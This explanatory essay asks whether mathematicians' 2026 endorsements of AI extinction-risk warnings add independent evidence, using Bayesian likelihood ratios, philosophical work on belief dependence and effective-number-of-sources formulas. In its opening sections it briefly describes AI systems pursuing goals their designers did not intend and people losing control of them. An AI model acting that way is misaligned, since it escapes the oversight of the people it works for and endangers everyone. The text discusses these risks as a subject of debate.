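# Whether expert endorsement of AI extinction-risk estimates adds independent evidence

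## The 2026 warnings, the mathematicians' letter and the question they raise

Some AI researchers take the possibility of human extinction from artificial intelligence seriously enough to estimate its probability. They usually worry that companies will build systems more capable than people at most tasks, fail to control what those systems pursue, and discover the mistake too late to correct it. Nothing like this has happened before, so nobody can calculate the probability from past cases. The estimates are individual judgements, and readers outside the field have to decide how far to trust them.

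In September 2026 an AI safety researcher put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. A week later 42 mathematicians with no significant connection to AI companies wrote to the president of the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's academy of science, to express their "extreme concern". Their letter appears to be an endorsement, meaning a public statement supporting a claim that someone else made first. An endorsement may add new information about the original claim or only repeat it under more respected names, and the headlines look much the same in either case.

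### The warnings of early September

On 9 September Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. In the post, quoted by Tom's Hardware (2026) in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He expected that they would soon have superhuman systems that could hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power.

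Coxon's complaint was largely about how the two companies behave. The number came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who warned of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years. He added that the company was "trying its best". His estimate is unusually definite for this subject because it specifies an outcome, a time limit and a minimum probability, though no maximum.

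Within a day of the warning, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported on 10 September that leading figures in the field had backed it. The report pictured Geoffrey Hinton, known as the "Godfather of AI" for his early work on neural networks, and quoted Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic. Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

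Christiano's statement is close to Hubinger's claim but not identical. It gives no figure, and people could permanently lose control of AI systems without everyone dying. His time frame also sounds shorter than a decade. More generally, backing a warning commits a person to less than making an estimate does. Someone can consider a colleague's estimate of 10 per cent defensible while privately putting the figure at 3 or 30 per cent.

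### The Fields medallists' declaration

Mathematicians had their own reasons to think about AI that week. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Two public statements by mathematicians followed in quick succession, and they are easy to confuse.

The earlier statement, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", was a joint declaration on mathematics and AI by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. It had little to do with extinction. Tao (2026), one of the 25, announced it on 11 September, and a week later it had over 7,000 signatures, according to *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

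The medallists complained that AI companies want to solve famous open problems to show what their models can do, whereas mathematicians want people to understand mathematics better. They feared that the "mass production" of AI-generated proofs would damage the human culture of the subject, as Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. They also presented mathematics as a test case for other scientific and creative professions and for society.

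The medallists used "misalignment" to mean a mismatch between the aims of an industry and the aims of a discipline. In AI safety, the word usually means that an AI system pursues goals its designers did not intend, which is the failure that many extinction scenarios start from. The debate that followed the letter was also about mathematics. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed and that AI systems will change it again. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, published a post explaining why he had not signed.

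Someone could consistently sign the declaration whether they put the risk of extinction at zero or at 50 per cent. The 7,000 signatures are therefore almost useless as evidence about extinction, and they do not belong in a count of mathematicians who are alarmed about it.

### The letter to the Royal Society

The second statement came on 16 September, when 42 Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society, all mathematicians, wrote to its president, Sir Paul Nurse. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* (2026) opens by expressing "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and about what this implies "for humanity and civilisation". Its second sentence states that none of the signatories has any significant involvement with AI companies.

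The organisers seem to have enforced that condition. Tao, a corresponding Fellow, supports the letter but was ineligible to sign because of his collaborations with the AI industry, as he explains in a note above Green (2026), *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*. Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician, announced the letter in that post. He said it was meant to answer people who suspect company hype by telling them that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is moving.

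The signatories' main evidence comes from their own subject. Three months earlier, they write, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as good at mathematics as a strong student, and since then those models have settled several problems that researchers had left open, a passage that Luckhurst (2026) quotes in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*. A fuller outline of the case appears in a Ukrainian digest of the press coverage, Kovalenko (2026), *Математики говорять про надзвичайну загрозу від ШІ*. It runs roughly as follows:

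- Current models already perform at the level of leading mathematicians in many areas, and there is a considerable chance that they will surpass people fairly soon.
- Progress this fast in mathematics is a reason to take seriously the risks in other areas, among them cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, biological and chemical agents, and disinformation.
- It would therefore be wrong to dismiss warnings of danger as exaggeration.
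- If society waits until the consequences are obvious to everyone, it will have lost the chance to respond in time.

Kovalenko does not always separate the mathematicians' reasoning from the journalist's, so the outline gives the general argument but may not reflect the letter's wording. The request is reported more clearly. The signatories urged the Royal Society to declare the situation an "emergency", as Times Higher Education reported in *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026), and to use its standing to convey that assessment to the government and the media. By Kovalenko's account, they did not propose a regulatory scheme or a moratorium on developing large language models.

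There is no good ground for saying that the 42 mathematicians put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent. Their letter came after Hubinger gave that estimate on 9 September, and they certainly supported taking such warnings seriously, but the opening of the letter contains no number. The figure appears in the coverage, where Luckhurst writes, in her own words, that the letter came in the wake of warnings by AI executives of a 10 per cent chance of extinction in the next decade. Hubinger is a safety researcher, not an executive, so Luckhurst's description makes the source of the estimate sound more senior than he is.

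"Extreme concern" is also compatible with a much lower figure. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, points out that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, a 1 per cent risk means more than 80 million expected deaths. A mathematician who put the risk at 1 per cent, a tenth of Hubinger's estimate, could still sign the letter sincerely.

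### From September to November

The organisers invited other mathematicians to add their names through a separate document, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026). Times Higher Education reported that the number of signatories had grown from 42 to almost 200 by 17 September. Two months later, Luckhurst put the number of additional endorsements at 500.

Not every prominent mathematician who considered the subject reached a view. Jacob Tsimerman announced on receiving a Fields Medal that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety, and in early September he set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers joined its scientific advisory panel and then published a long post on 16 October. He writes that he accepted because he does not know how worried he ought to be, and says that he is no expert. He also remarks that a 30 per cent chance of extinction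 within five years is "not an extreme position" in some circles, which suggests how widely estimates vary.

On 29 October the Royal Society held a meeting, *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, which Green convened with his Oxford colleague Jon Keating. About 300 people filled the room. Luckhurst gives the online audience as 700, and *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (Plus Maths, 2026) gives it as more than 750. Green opened by saying that mathematics could have a golden age but that "much of what we value is under threat".

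The programme was closer to the medallists' declaration than to the letter. *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), on the blog Number 10, reproduces the society's introduction to its summary note of 16 November. The introduction lists mathematical discovery, the verification of proofs, human understanding, publishing, recognition, research culture and the position of early-career researchers, but not extinction. Luckhurst doubts that the signatories had a conference in mind when they asked for an emergency. The meeting changes very little for a reader trying to judge the risk, who still has to assess the letter.

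### The claim at issue

Evidence must be for a specific claim, and "AI is dangerous" is too vague to test. From here on, the target claim is that a careful assessor with all the available evidence would put the risk of extinction from AI within ten years at 10 per cent or more.

The assessor is imaginary and serves to separate what the evidence supports from what actual people believe, since they have seen only some of the evidence and may weigh it badly. "Available" evidence includes what AI companies know about their own systems as well as what they have published. The threshold follows Hubinger's estimate and is crude. If the right figure is 8 per cent, the target claim is false, although 8 per cent would be an appalling risk. Gowers's example of 30 per cent within five years is well above the threshold and would make the claim true.

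The target claim is about the size of a risk, which is different from claiming that extinction will happen. An engineer who finds corrosion in a bridge learns that it is more likely to collapse than people thought. The bridge may well stand for another fifty years, but the engineer will still have been right about the corrosion. Similarly, a good argument that the risk from AI is 10 per cent also implies a 90 per cent chance of survival.

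This also limits how far events can settle the matter. Suppose the assessor's figure is 15 per cent if the target claim is true and 1 per cent if it is false. The chance of humanity surviving the decade is then 85 per cent in the first case and 99 per cent in the second. Because survival is likely either way, it would be only weak evidence in 2036 about whether Hubinger's estimate was sound in 2026. Extinction would be much stronger evidence, but nobody would be left to use it. People therefore have to judge the target claim by the arguments and evidence available beforehand, including expert opinion.

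### How evidence changes a probability

A credence is a person's confidence in a claim, given as a probability. Someone with a credence of 20 per cent in the target claim thinks it four times as likely to be false as true. Probability theory has an exact rule for how a credence should change with new evidence, and the rule is easiest to use with odds.

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20 per cent is the same as odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4. Prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence: it is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule, known as the odds form of Bayes' theorem, is

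posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Let T be the target claim and E the evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of T after learning E is P(E given T) × P(T) / P(E), and the probability that T is false is P(E given not-T) × P(not-T) / P(E). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E), so the odds of T after learning E equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a reader has considered Hubinger's estimate and now has a credence of 20 per cent in the target claim (all numbers here are illustrative). Then the mathematicians' letter appears. The reader judges that there was a 60 per cent chance of such a letter if the target claim is true and a 30 per cent chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, so the posterior odds are 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, and the reader's credence rises to about 33 per cent.

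The strength of the evidence from the mathematicians' letter depends on how much more likely the letter was if the target claim is true than if it is false. Had the reader thought the letter 60 per cent likely in both cases, the ratio would have been 1 and the credence would have stayed at 20 per cent, however eminent the signatories. The more easily people who reject the target claim could have signed, the closer the ratio comes to 1, so it matters that a person who puts the risk at 1 per cent could sign.

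The order of events also matters. The reader's 20 per cent already takes account of Hubinger's warning, so the likelihood ratio should reflect only what the letter adds to it. The 60 and the 30 are therefore both probabilities that the letter would appear given that Hubinger had already spoken. If the mathematicians wrote mainly because an AI researcher had alarmed them, they might have written much the same letter whether that researcher was right or wrong.

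In the same example, the assessor's earlier figures put the probability of extinction at 15 per cent if the target claim is true and 1 per cent if it is false. A reader with a credence of 20 per cent in the target claim therefore has a probability of extinction of 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8 per cent. After the letter, this rises to about 5.7 per cent. The letter raises the reader's credence that the risk is high by 13 points, but the probability of extinction by only about 2 points. Even certainty about the target claim would raise that probability no higher than 15 per cent.

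The letter of 16 September raises the probability of the target claim only if these mathematicians were more likely to write it if the claim is true than if it is false. If they were, the next question is how much more likely. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 would move the imaginary reader from 20 per cent to about 22, while a ratio of 10 would move the same reader to about 71.

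## What makes a second opinion independent of the first

A sceptic might say that the mathematicians' letter only repeated an AI researcher's warning, so it gave no new evidence to anyone who had already read that warning. That may be unfair to these 42 people, but the same reasoning could apply to other endorsements, and philosophers have disputed it for about twenty-five years.

### The argument that an endorser adds nothing

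The sceptic's reasoning needs four premises:

1. The reader has already taken the source's statement into account.
2. The endorser supports the claim because the source made it.
3. Someone who supports a claim because a source made it would have supported it just as readily had it been false, so long as the source had still made it.
4. New evidence raises the probability of a claim only if, given what the reader already knows, it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false.

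If all four are true, the endorsement leaves the reader's credence where it was.

The premise about evidence is hard to dispute because it only restates the role of the likelihood ratio. The premise about what the reader already knows is false for some people. Someone who has heard of the letter but not of Hubinger's estimate learns something about the estimate from the letter, even if the signatories only repeated it.

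Most of the disagreement is about whether relying on a source means following it even when it is wrong. A journal referee relies on the author for every line of a proof, but will usually reject a proof with a hole in it. Similarly, a signatory could have learned of the danger from an AI researcher and still have been ready to dismiss a bad case for it. Whether an endorser adds evidence depends on what they would have done if the claim had been false, which cannot be determined from their reliance alone.

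### Goldman's reflector

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considered a layperson who must choose between two disagreeing experts and is tempted to side with the one with more supporters. He offered two cases against relying on the number of supporters. In one, a guru's disciples believe whatever he believes. In the other, someone hears a rumour from four people in turn, all of whom accepted it uncritically. It seems wrong to treat the later tellings as confirmation of the first.

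The disciples may be reliable. They share all the guru's beliefs on the subject, so if he is right nine times in ten, each of them is too. Goldman used this against a model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, in which a listener should move some way towards the opinion of anyone who does better than random guessing, because under that rule a guru could strengthen his case by recruiting more disciples.

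Goldman's own test comes from the odds form of Bayes' theorem. Let T be the target claim, D a developer's statement in support of it, and E another person's endorsement. The likelihood ratio of the statement and the endorsement together is P(D and E given T) / P(D and E given not-T). The probability of getting both is the probability of the statement multiplied by the probability of the endorsement given the statement, so the joint ratio splits into two factors:

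[P(D given T) / P(D given not-T)] × [P(E given D and T) / P(E given D and not-T)].

The left-hand factor is the ratio for the statement alone, which the reader has already used. The right-hand factor is the conditional likelihood ratio of the endorsement, and it is everything the endorsement adds. A disciple agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so both probabilities in this second ratio are 1. The right-hand factor is therefore 1, and the joint ratio equals the ratio for the statement alone.

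A second believer adds evidence for a claim only if, given that the source holds it, they were more likely to agree if it is true than if it is false. Someone who agrees with the source 80 per cent of the time, or only 40 per cent, adds no evidence if that rate is the same for true claims and false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector", or reflector for short.

An endorser's opinion is independent when something in the way they reached it could have stopped them from agreeing with a mistaken source. The endorser may not rely on the source at all, like another eyewitness or a laboratory that runs its own experiment. Or the endorser may start from the source's reasons, look for objections the source never considered, and agree only after finding that those objections fail. Goldman thinks laypeople can often presume at least some of this independence among scientists,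 who habitually criticise each other.

### A worked example

Suppose a reader starts with a credence of 20 per cent in the target claim, or odds of 1 to 4. An AI developer then says publicly that the claim is true, and the reader gives this statement a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds become 3 to 4, and the credence rises to about 43 per cent. The table shows the reader's credence after one more person agrees. All the numbers are illustrative.

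| Who agrees with the developer | Probability of agreeing if the claim is true | Probability of agreeing if it is false | Conditional likelihood ratio | Reader's credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reflector | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 43% |
| An occasional copier | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 50% |
| A selective endorser | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 60% |
| A fully independent assessor | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 69% |

A selective endorser relies on the developer but would be less likely to endorse the claim if it were false. If their endorsement is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, it raises the odds from 3/4 to 3/2, a credence of 60 per cent. The independent assessor's endorsement is three times as likely when the claim is true, so it raises the odds from 3/4 to 9/4, a credence of about 69 per cent.

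The occasional copier has an even chance of repeating the developer without thinking and an even chance of working the question out as well as the independent assessor would. The probability that the copier agrees with the developer is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the claim is true, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. Agreement from this partly dependent source is therefore still evidence for the claim, but weaker evidence than the independent assessor's agreement.

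Independence allows the reader to use the assessor's own likelihood ratio at full strength, without adjusting it for the developer's statement. The size of that ratio depends on the assessor's competence. The independent assessor in the example brings the reader to 69 per cent rather than 60 because their ratio is 3. An independent assessor with a ratio of 2 would also have brought the reader to 60 per cent, and one who was little better than chance would have barely changed the reader's estimate. The gap between 60 and 69 per cent therefore doesn't measure the value of independence, and a careful endorser who started from the developer's reasons can provide more evidence than a mediocre judge who has never heard of the developer.

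On the same numbers, the probability that the selective endorser declines to support the developer's statement after reading it is 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false. A refusal therefore lowers the reader's odds from 3/4 to 3/7, and their credence from 43 to 30 per cent. A reflector's refusal changes neither, since it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. In general, an endorsement can raise the reader's credence only if a refusal from the same person would have lowered it. Readers may find it easier to judge whether a refusal would have lowered their credence than to estimate a likelihood ratio.

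### Common causes without contact

Whether an endorser has talked to the source or read the source's work is a poor test of independence, though people often use it. A referee who has read every word of an author's proof still adds evidence, while people who have never been in contact may add nothing to one another's evidence.

Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) gives an example of the latter. In it, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by how it struts, a method that is right 90 per cent of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. A chicken walks past and they all judge it to be male. A bystander who knows how they did it should be 90 per cent confident that they are right, just as if only one person had looked. This is so even if they discovered the method separately and never met, because once one of them judged the chicken to be male, all the others were certain to agree.

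Correlation between opinions is also a poor test of independence, because good judges tend to agree simply by being right. Two students who each answer five questions in six correctly will agree on at least two thirds of the questions, even if neither copies. A better test is conditional independence, which allows for this agreement by requiring only that one opinion doesn't help to predict the other once we know whether the claim is true. The students in Barnett's classroom might fail this test. If the teacher explained some topics well and others badly, they will tend to get the same questions wrong, so one student's mistake makes another's more likely.

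Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, trace dependence between people's opinions to common causes, meaning anything that influences more than one person's opinion. They imagine jurors who take a kinder view of the defendant when the sun is shining. Even if the defendant is innocent, learning that one juror voted to acquit makes it more likely that the weather was fine, and hence that the next juror will acquit too. This can happen even if the jurors never speak to each other. Shared evidence works similarly and can do more damage. When a pregnancy test gives a false negative, a whole team of doctors can read it competently and all be wrong, and adding more doctors would not help.

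Two people who have never spoken can still hold correlated opinions if they have read the same things. Suppose the developer and an outsider both took their view straight from one essay, which would have reached an alarming conclusion with probability 0.6 if the target claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Each opinion alone has a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves a reader who starts at 20 per cent to 43 per cent. Hearing both opinions leaves the reader at 43 per cent, because each person reports what the essay concluded and the combined ratio is still 3. A reader who did not know about the essay would multiply 3 by 3 and arrive at 69 per cent.

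Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that if no opinion influences any other, the opinions are independent once all their common causes are held fixed. For a reader who knows what the essay said, the outsider's agreement with it is no further surprise. But multiplying likelihood ratios requires the opinions to be independent once the truth of the claim alone is held fixed, which is a stronger condition. They show that this holds when the truth is the only common cause, which they regard as rare in real life. That seems right, because most people with opinions on a subject share teachers, books, methods or newspapers.

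The condition is even harder to meet for forecasts. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a murder trial in which the jurors learn that the defendant had bought cyanide. The purchase made the murder possible and influenced the jurors' opinions, but the murder itself did not cause those opinions. Opinions about extinction by 2036 have the same structure, because an event that has not happened cannot influence what anyone believes now. If people's beliefs track the risk at all, they do so through present conditions, such as what AI systems can do, and those conditions are a common cause of the opinions of everyone who studies them.

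Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, distinguish between people who share evidence, people who confer, and people who share a background, such as their training. All three can produce the same pattern of agreement, but they differ in how strong that agreement is as evidence. In the experiments they review, laypeople fail to see how redundant opinions based on the same evidence are, though they seem to judge shared backgrounds more accurately.

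Pilditch and colleagues also warn that the Bayesian methods that work for a few sources cannot currently represent even a small social network, where a reader's sources also listen to each other. The percentages above illustrate a principle, but nobody could actually compute them for the AI research community.

### Dependence that makes agreement more valuable

Dependence between two opinions does not always make their agreement weaker evidence, as one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples can be used to show. An intelligence agency knows that two suspects will hold a meeting if, and only if, both leave their houses at noon. A different agent watches each house, and the two agents cannot communicate. Each comes to believe that the meeting will happen on seeing their own suspect leave.

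Suppose each suspect leaves at noon on half of all days, regardless of what the other does. The probability of a meeting is then 25 per cent, and it rises to 50 per cent once one agent believes in it, a likelihood ratio of 3. Two conditionally independent opinions with that ratio would raise the agency's probability of a meeting to 75 per cent. But once both agents believe in the meeting, it is certain. They can never both be wrong, because on days without a meeting at least one suspect stays at home and at least one agent sees it.

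Barnett reaches a similar result for people with complementary strengths. If two students are weak on different topics, they rarely make the same mistake, and their agreement can be stronger evidence than that of two equally good students whose errors are unrelated. Such cases are probably less common than shared errors, but they may matter for complicated claims. An argument for a high risk of extinction might assume both that AI systems will soon become very capable and that people will fail to control them. Someone who can judge only the first claim and someone who can judge only the second could be more informative together than two people who know a little about each.

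### Objections from followers who choose their source

Goldman's disciples are an extreme case, and two philosophers have argued that he drew too strong a conclusion from them. David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), denies that, as a general rule, a dependent opinion adds nothing, and holds that Goldman's formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of this debate in Portuguese, illustrate Coady's reasoning with a weather forecaster. Several sensible people believe that tomorrow will be cold because the forecaster said so. They may be bad at forecasting the weather and still be good judges of forecasters, perhaps because they have followed this one's record for years. Learning that they trust the forecaster should then make a newcomer more confident in the forecast.

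According to Alves and Posselt, Coady objects that Goldman's formal argument holds certain probabilities constant when they should change as the newcomer learns more. Coady also has in mind a follower who is more discriminating than a disciple. This follower recognises that the source is an expert in a particular field and repeats what the source says within that field, but would not repeat the source's views on everything else.

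In *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), Jennifer Lackey distinguishes autonomous from non-autonomous dependence by how the follower treats the source. An autonomous follower assesses how reliable the source is, watches for reasons to doubt what the source says, and compares it with what they already believe. Alves and Posselt adapt one of her cases. Catarina and Daniel, both food analysts, test a pizza and disagree about whether it contains gluten. Abigail, another analyst, was not there, but she knows Catarina's work and sides with her. Abigail's belief rests entirely on Catarina's word, but she assessed it using her own knowledge of food analysis and would have questioned a report that made no sense. Lackey concludes that Abigail's belief counts as additional support.

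A non-autonomous follower simply repeats the source's opinion. Lackey agrees that this repetition adds nothing, but she attributes this to the follower's irrationality. Someone who would believe a thoroughly unreliable source just as readily is not forming beliefs rationally, and so is not the equal of the people whose opinions are being weighed. She therefore sees no need for a further principle that dependent opinions don't count.

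Barnett defends such a principle, which he notes Adam Elga, another philosopher, thought "completely uncontroversial". He replies to Lackey that perfectly rational people can also add nothing. The chicken-watchers, for example, have good evidence for their method and apply it without error, but a million of them provide no more evidence than one. Barnett therefore asks whether someone who knew the circumstances could have predicted the agreement. If one opinion makes the other certain, the two together provide only as much evidence as that one alone.

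Barnett recognises that a second opinion can be worthless even when nobody could predict it with certainty from the first. He imagines a student who rolls a die before each question, writes the opposite of his neighbour's answer if he rolls a six, and copies the answer if he doesn't. Nobody can be sure what he will write, and he will usually be right if his neighbour is good, but his answers add no evidence to his neighbour's. Barnett treats this as a mixture of dependence and random noise. Goldman's ratio already covers the case, because the student agrees with his neighbour five times in six whether the neighbour is right or wrong.

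### Disciples, a referee and a trusting colleague

Everyone in this debate can accept that the guru's disciples add no evidence if they are as slavish as Goldman describes, but there is disagreement about why. Coady would want to know how the disciples came to follow this guru. If they had compared him with rival gurus and picked him for his record, their choice would be evidence about him, but disciples born into the community made no such choice. Lackey would say that the disciples are irrational. This is true but seems incomplete, because a disciple of an excellent guru is as accurate as the guru, and it is odd to dismiss an accurate opinion because of how the disciple formed it. Barnett's explanation fits better. The disciple's opinion is redundant because anyone who knows what the guru thinks already knows what the disciple thinks.

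The referee adds something on all four accounts, but only if they might have rejected a bad proof. Suppose, using figures from Barnett's students, that the author's proofs are correct five times in six, and that the referee passes every correct proof but catches half of the faulty ones. The conditional likelihood ratio of approval is then 1 / 0.5 = 2, which raises the reader's credence that the proof is correct from about 83 to about 91 per cent. A referee whom the editor knows to approve everything adds nothing, however long they spent reading. Barnett's view gives clearer guidance here than Lackey's, because Lackey's criteria concern how conscientiously the follower behaves, and a conscientious person can be unable to find the mistakes that matter.

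The hardest case is the colleague who has not read the proof and believes the theorem because she trusts the person who proved it. She would apparently have believed it whether it was true or false, which would make her a reflector. Coady and Lackey would still count her opinion, and a calculation suggests that they can be right even if Goldman's inequality holds.

In this example, the reader cannot tell whether the developer whose statement brought them to 43 per cent is a good or poor judge of the risk, and thinks the two equally likely. A good judge would make the statement with probability 0.9 if the target claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. A poor judge would make it with probability 0.3 either way. The average probability of the statement is therefore 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, which gives the original ratio of 3. A colleague of the developer then endorses the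 statement without looking at the arguments. She backs good judges with probability 0.8 and poor ones with probability 0.4.

Once the developer has made the claim, the chance that he is a good judge is 75 per cent if the claim is true and only 25 per cent if it is false, because good judges seldom raise false alarms. The probability that the colleague backs him is therefore 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7 if the claim is true, and 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5 if it is false. Her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, so it raises the reader's credence from 43 to about 51 per cent, even though she knows nothing about the risk itself.

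For any given developer, the colleague is equally likely to agree whether the claim is true or false, so she is a reflector to someone who already knows how good the developer is. For a reader who does not know, her agreement is some evidence that the developer is good, and therefore that the claim is true. Coady is right that followers of this sort can raise a newcomer's credence. But Goldman's inequality uses the newcomer's own probabilities, so the colleague does not count as a reflector under it.

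There is also a limit to how much her endorsement can add. An endorsement from a colleague who backed every good judge and no poor ones would have a ratio of 3 and raise the reader's estimate to 69 per cent. The reader would then know that the developer was a good judge, so further testimonials to his judgement would add nothing.

How much a second opinion adds also depends on what the reader already knew. Barnett imagines a student who vets a classmate and, finding her reliable, copies her answer. Someone who already knew the result of the vetting learns nothing from the copying. The student's good opinion of the classmate is a reason to trust her answers, but it would be just as good a reason if he had missed the exam. By the same reasoning, if the reader already knew that the colleague thought highly of the prover, her agreement about this particular theorem adds nothing. A mathematician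 who backed the September warnings because Geoffrey Hinton is a distinguished scientist would be relying on a reputation that newspaper readers already know about. One who had worked with an AI researcher and seen how carefully that person weighs evidence would be telling them something new.

Many endorsers fall between the referee and the colleague. They have heard an argument and found it convincing without checking every step. Barnett suggests asking how likely they would have been to be persuaded if the argument were good, and how likely if it were bad. The gap between these two probabilities is smaller when the speaker is charismatic or the audience wants to agree, and larger when the listener habitually argues back.

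A person's opinion may be independent on one claim and dependent on another. Barnett points out that these terms apply to opinions, and only loosely to people, since the same student may copy one answer and work out the next. The Royal Society letter covers topics from AI's recent progress in mathematics to what the pace of development means for civilisation. A signatory could have observed the progress independently while repeating someone else's view of the danger.

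## How much many signatures add to a few

The Royal Society letter began with 42 signatories, and by November about 500 other mathematicians had endorsed it. They almost certainly did not all reach their opinions independently, since they share a profession, they watched the same AI systems improve at mathematics, and the later ones had read the letter before they signed. If their opinions had been independent, the full list would be far stronger evidence than the original 42 signatures. A statistical formula for a similar problem implies that the extra 500 add surprisingly little.

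### The effective number of sources

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, considered several sources that estimate the same unknown quantity and whose errors are related. They showed that such a group provides only as much information as some smaller number of independent sources, which is the effective number of sources. If there are n sources and the correlation between the errors of any two is r, the effective number is

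n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

A correlation of 0 means that one person's error does not help predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means that everyone makes the same error.

The formula follows from splitting each person's error into a part that everyone shares, perhaps because they all relied on the same misleading report, and a part that is the person's own. Let v be the variance of each person's total error, a measure of how large the errors typically are. The shared part then has variance rv and the personal part (1 − r)v. When the n estimates are averaged, the personal parts tend to cancel and their variance falls to (1 − r)v/n, but the shared part doesn't change. The average therefore has an error variance of rv + (1 − r)v/n. An average of m independent estimates would have an error variance of v/m, and setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

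As n grows, the personal part shrinks towards zero and the common part remains, so the effective number can never exceed 1/r. The table applies the formula to the letter, using illustrative correlations.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number, 42 signatories | Effective number, 542 signatories | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.8 | 84.6 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 2.00 | 2 |
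| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the original 42 are worth slightly less than two independent opinions, and the next 500 add about a twentieth of one. Even at 0.1, the extra 500 add only 1.6, and they make a large difference only if the correlation is close to zero. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) called it surprising that an additional expert usually adds very little when their views correlate with the existing experts' views.

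Nobody has measured the correlation for mathematicians' opinions about extinction, but there are figures for other experts. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual page sales from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, which would make the 13 forecasters equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. The *Time* figure may be too high for this purpose, because it measures agreement between forecasts, and good forecasters agree partly because they are right. Still, a correlation of 0.5 doesn't look extreme for people who all have the same information. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) reports the same sharply diminishing gains when economists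 average the predictions of more and more professional forecasters.

Broomell and Budescu also modelled where these correlations come from. In their model, each expert weighs a set of cues, such as medical tests or past share prices, and makes some random errors. Experts agree more when the cues are correlated and when they weight the cues similarly. They agree less when their random errors are larger, so a low correlation isn't good in itself.

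This affects whom the organisers of a letter should recruit. Broomell and Budescu cite earlier work by Robin Hogarth, who found that it is better to add experts who lower the group's average correlation than to add those with the best individual records. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, one more person as accurate as a signatory, but with errors unrelated to the other signatories', would add a whole independent opinion, more than twenty times what the 500 extra mathematicians add.

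### Signatures are not estimates

The formula applies to numerical estimates whose errors are equally variable and equally correlated. A signature is a decision to support a text, and people with very different estimates can sign the same letter, so the signatures don't provide estimates to average or errors to measure.

The formula's assumption of equal correlation is also doubtful here. Later signatories could see who had already signed, so their opinions probably depend more on the original 42 than the formula allows. Times Higher Education reported that the total approached 200 within a day, which left little time to investigate the question afresh, though many of the later signatories may have made up their minds during the summer.

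A reader can still use the effective number as a rule of thumb. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) suggest that if five partly dependent people are worth three independent ones, each opinion should get a weight of 3/5. With likelihood ratios, this means raising each person's ratio to the power of 3/5 before multiplying the results together. They leave open whether any simple formula handles correlated opinions in general.

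Suppose every signatory is a selective endorser who was twice as likely to sign if the target claim is true as if it is false, and a reader starts with a credence of 20 per cent after allowing for Hubinger's warning. If the reader treated the 42 signatories as independent, they would multiply their starting odds by 2 to the power of 42 and get odds of about a trillion to one in favour of the claim, which is absurd. If the 42 are worth 1.95 independent opinions, the combined ratio is 2 to the power of 1.95, or about 3.9, and the reader's credence rises to 49 per cent. The 500 additional endorsements then raise it to 50 per cent.

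### Juries that share their evidence

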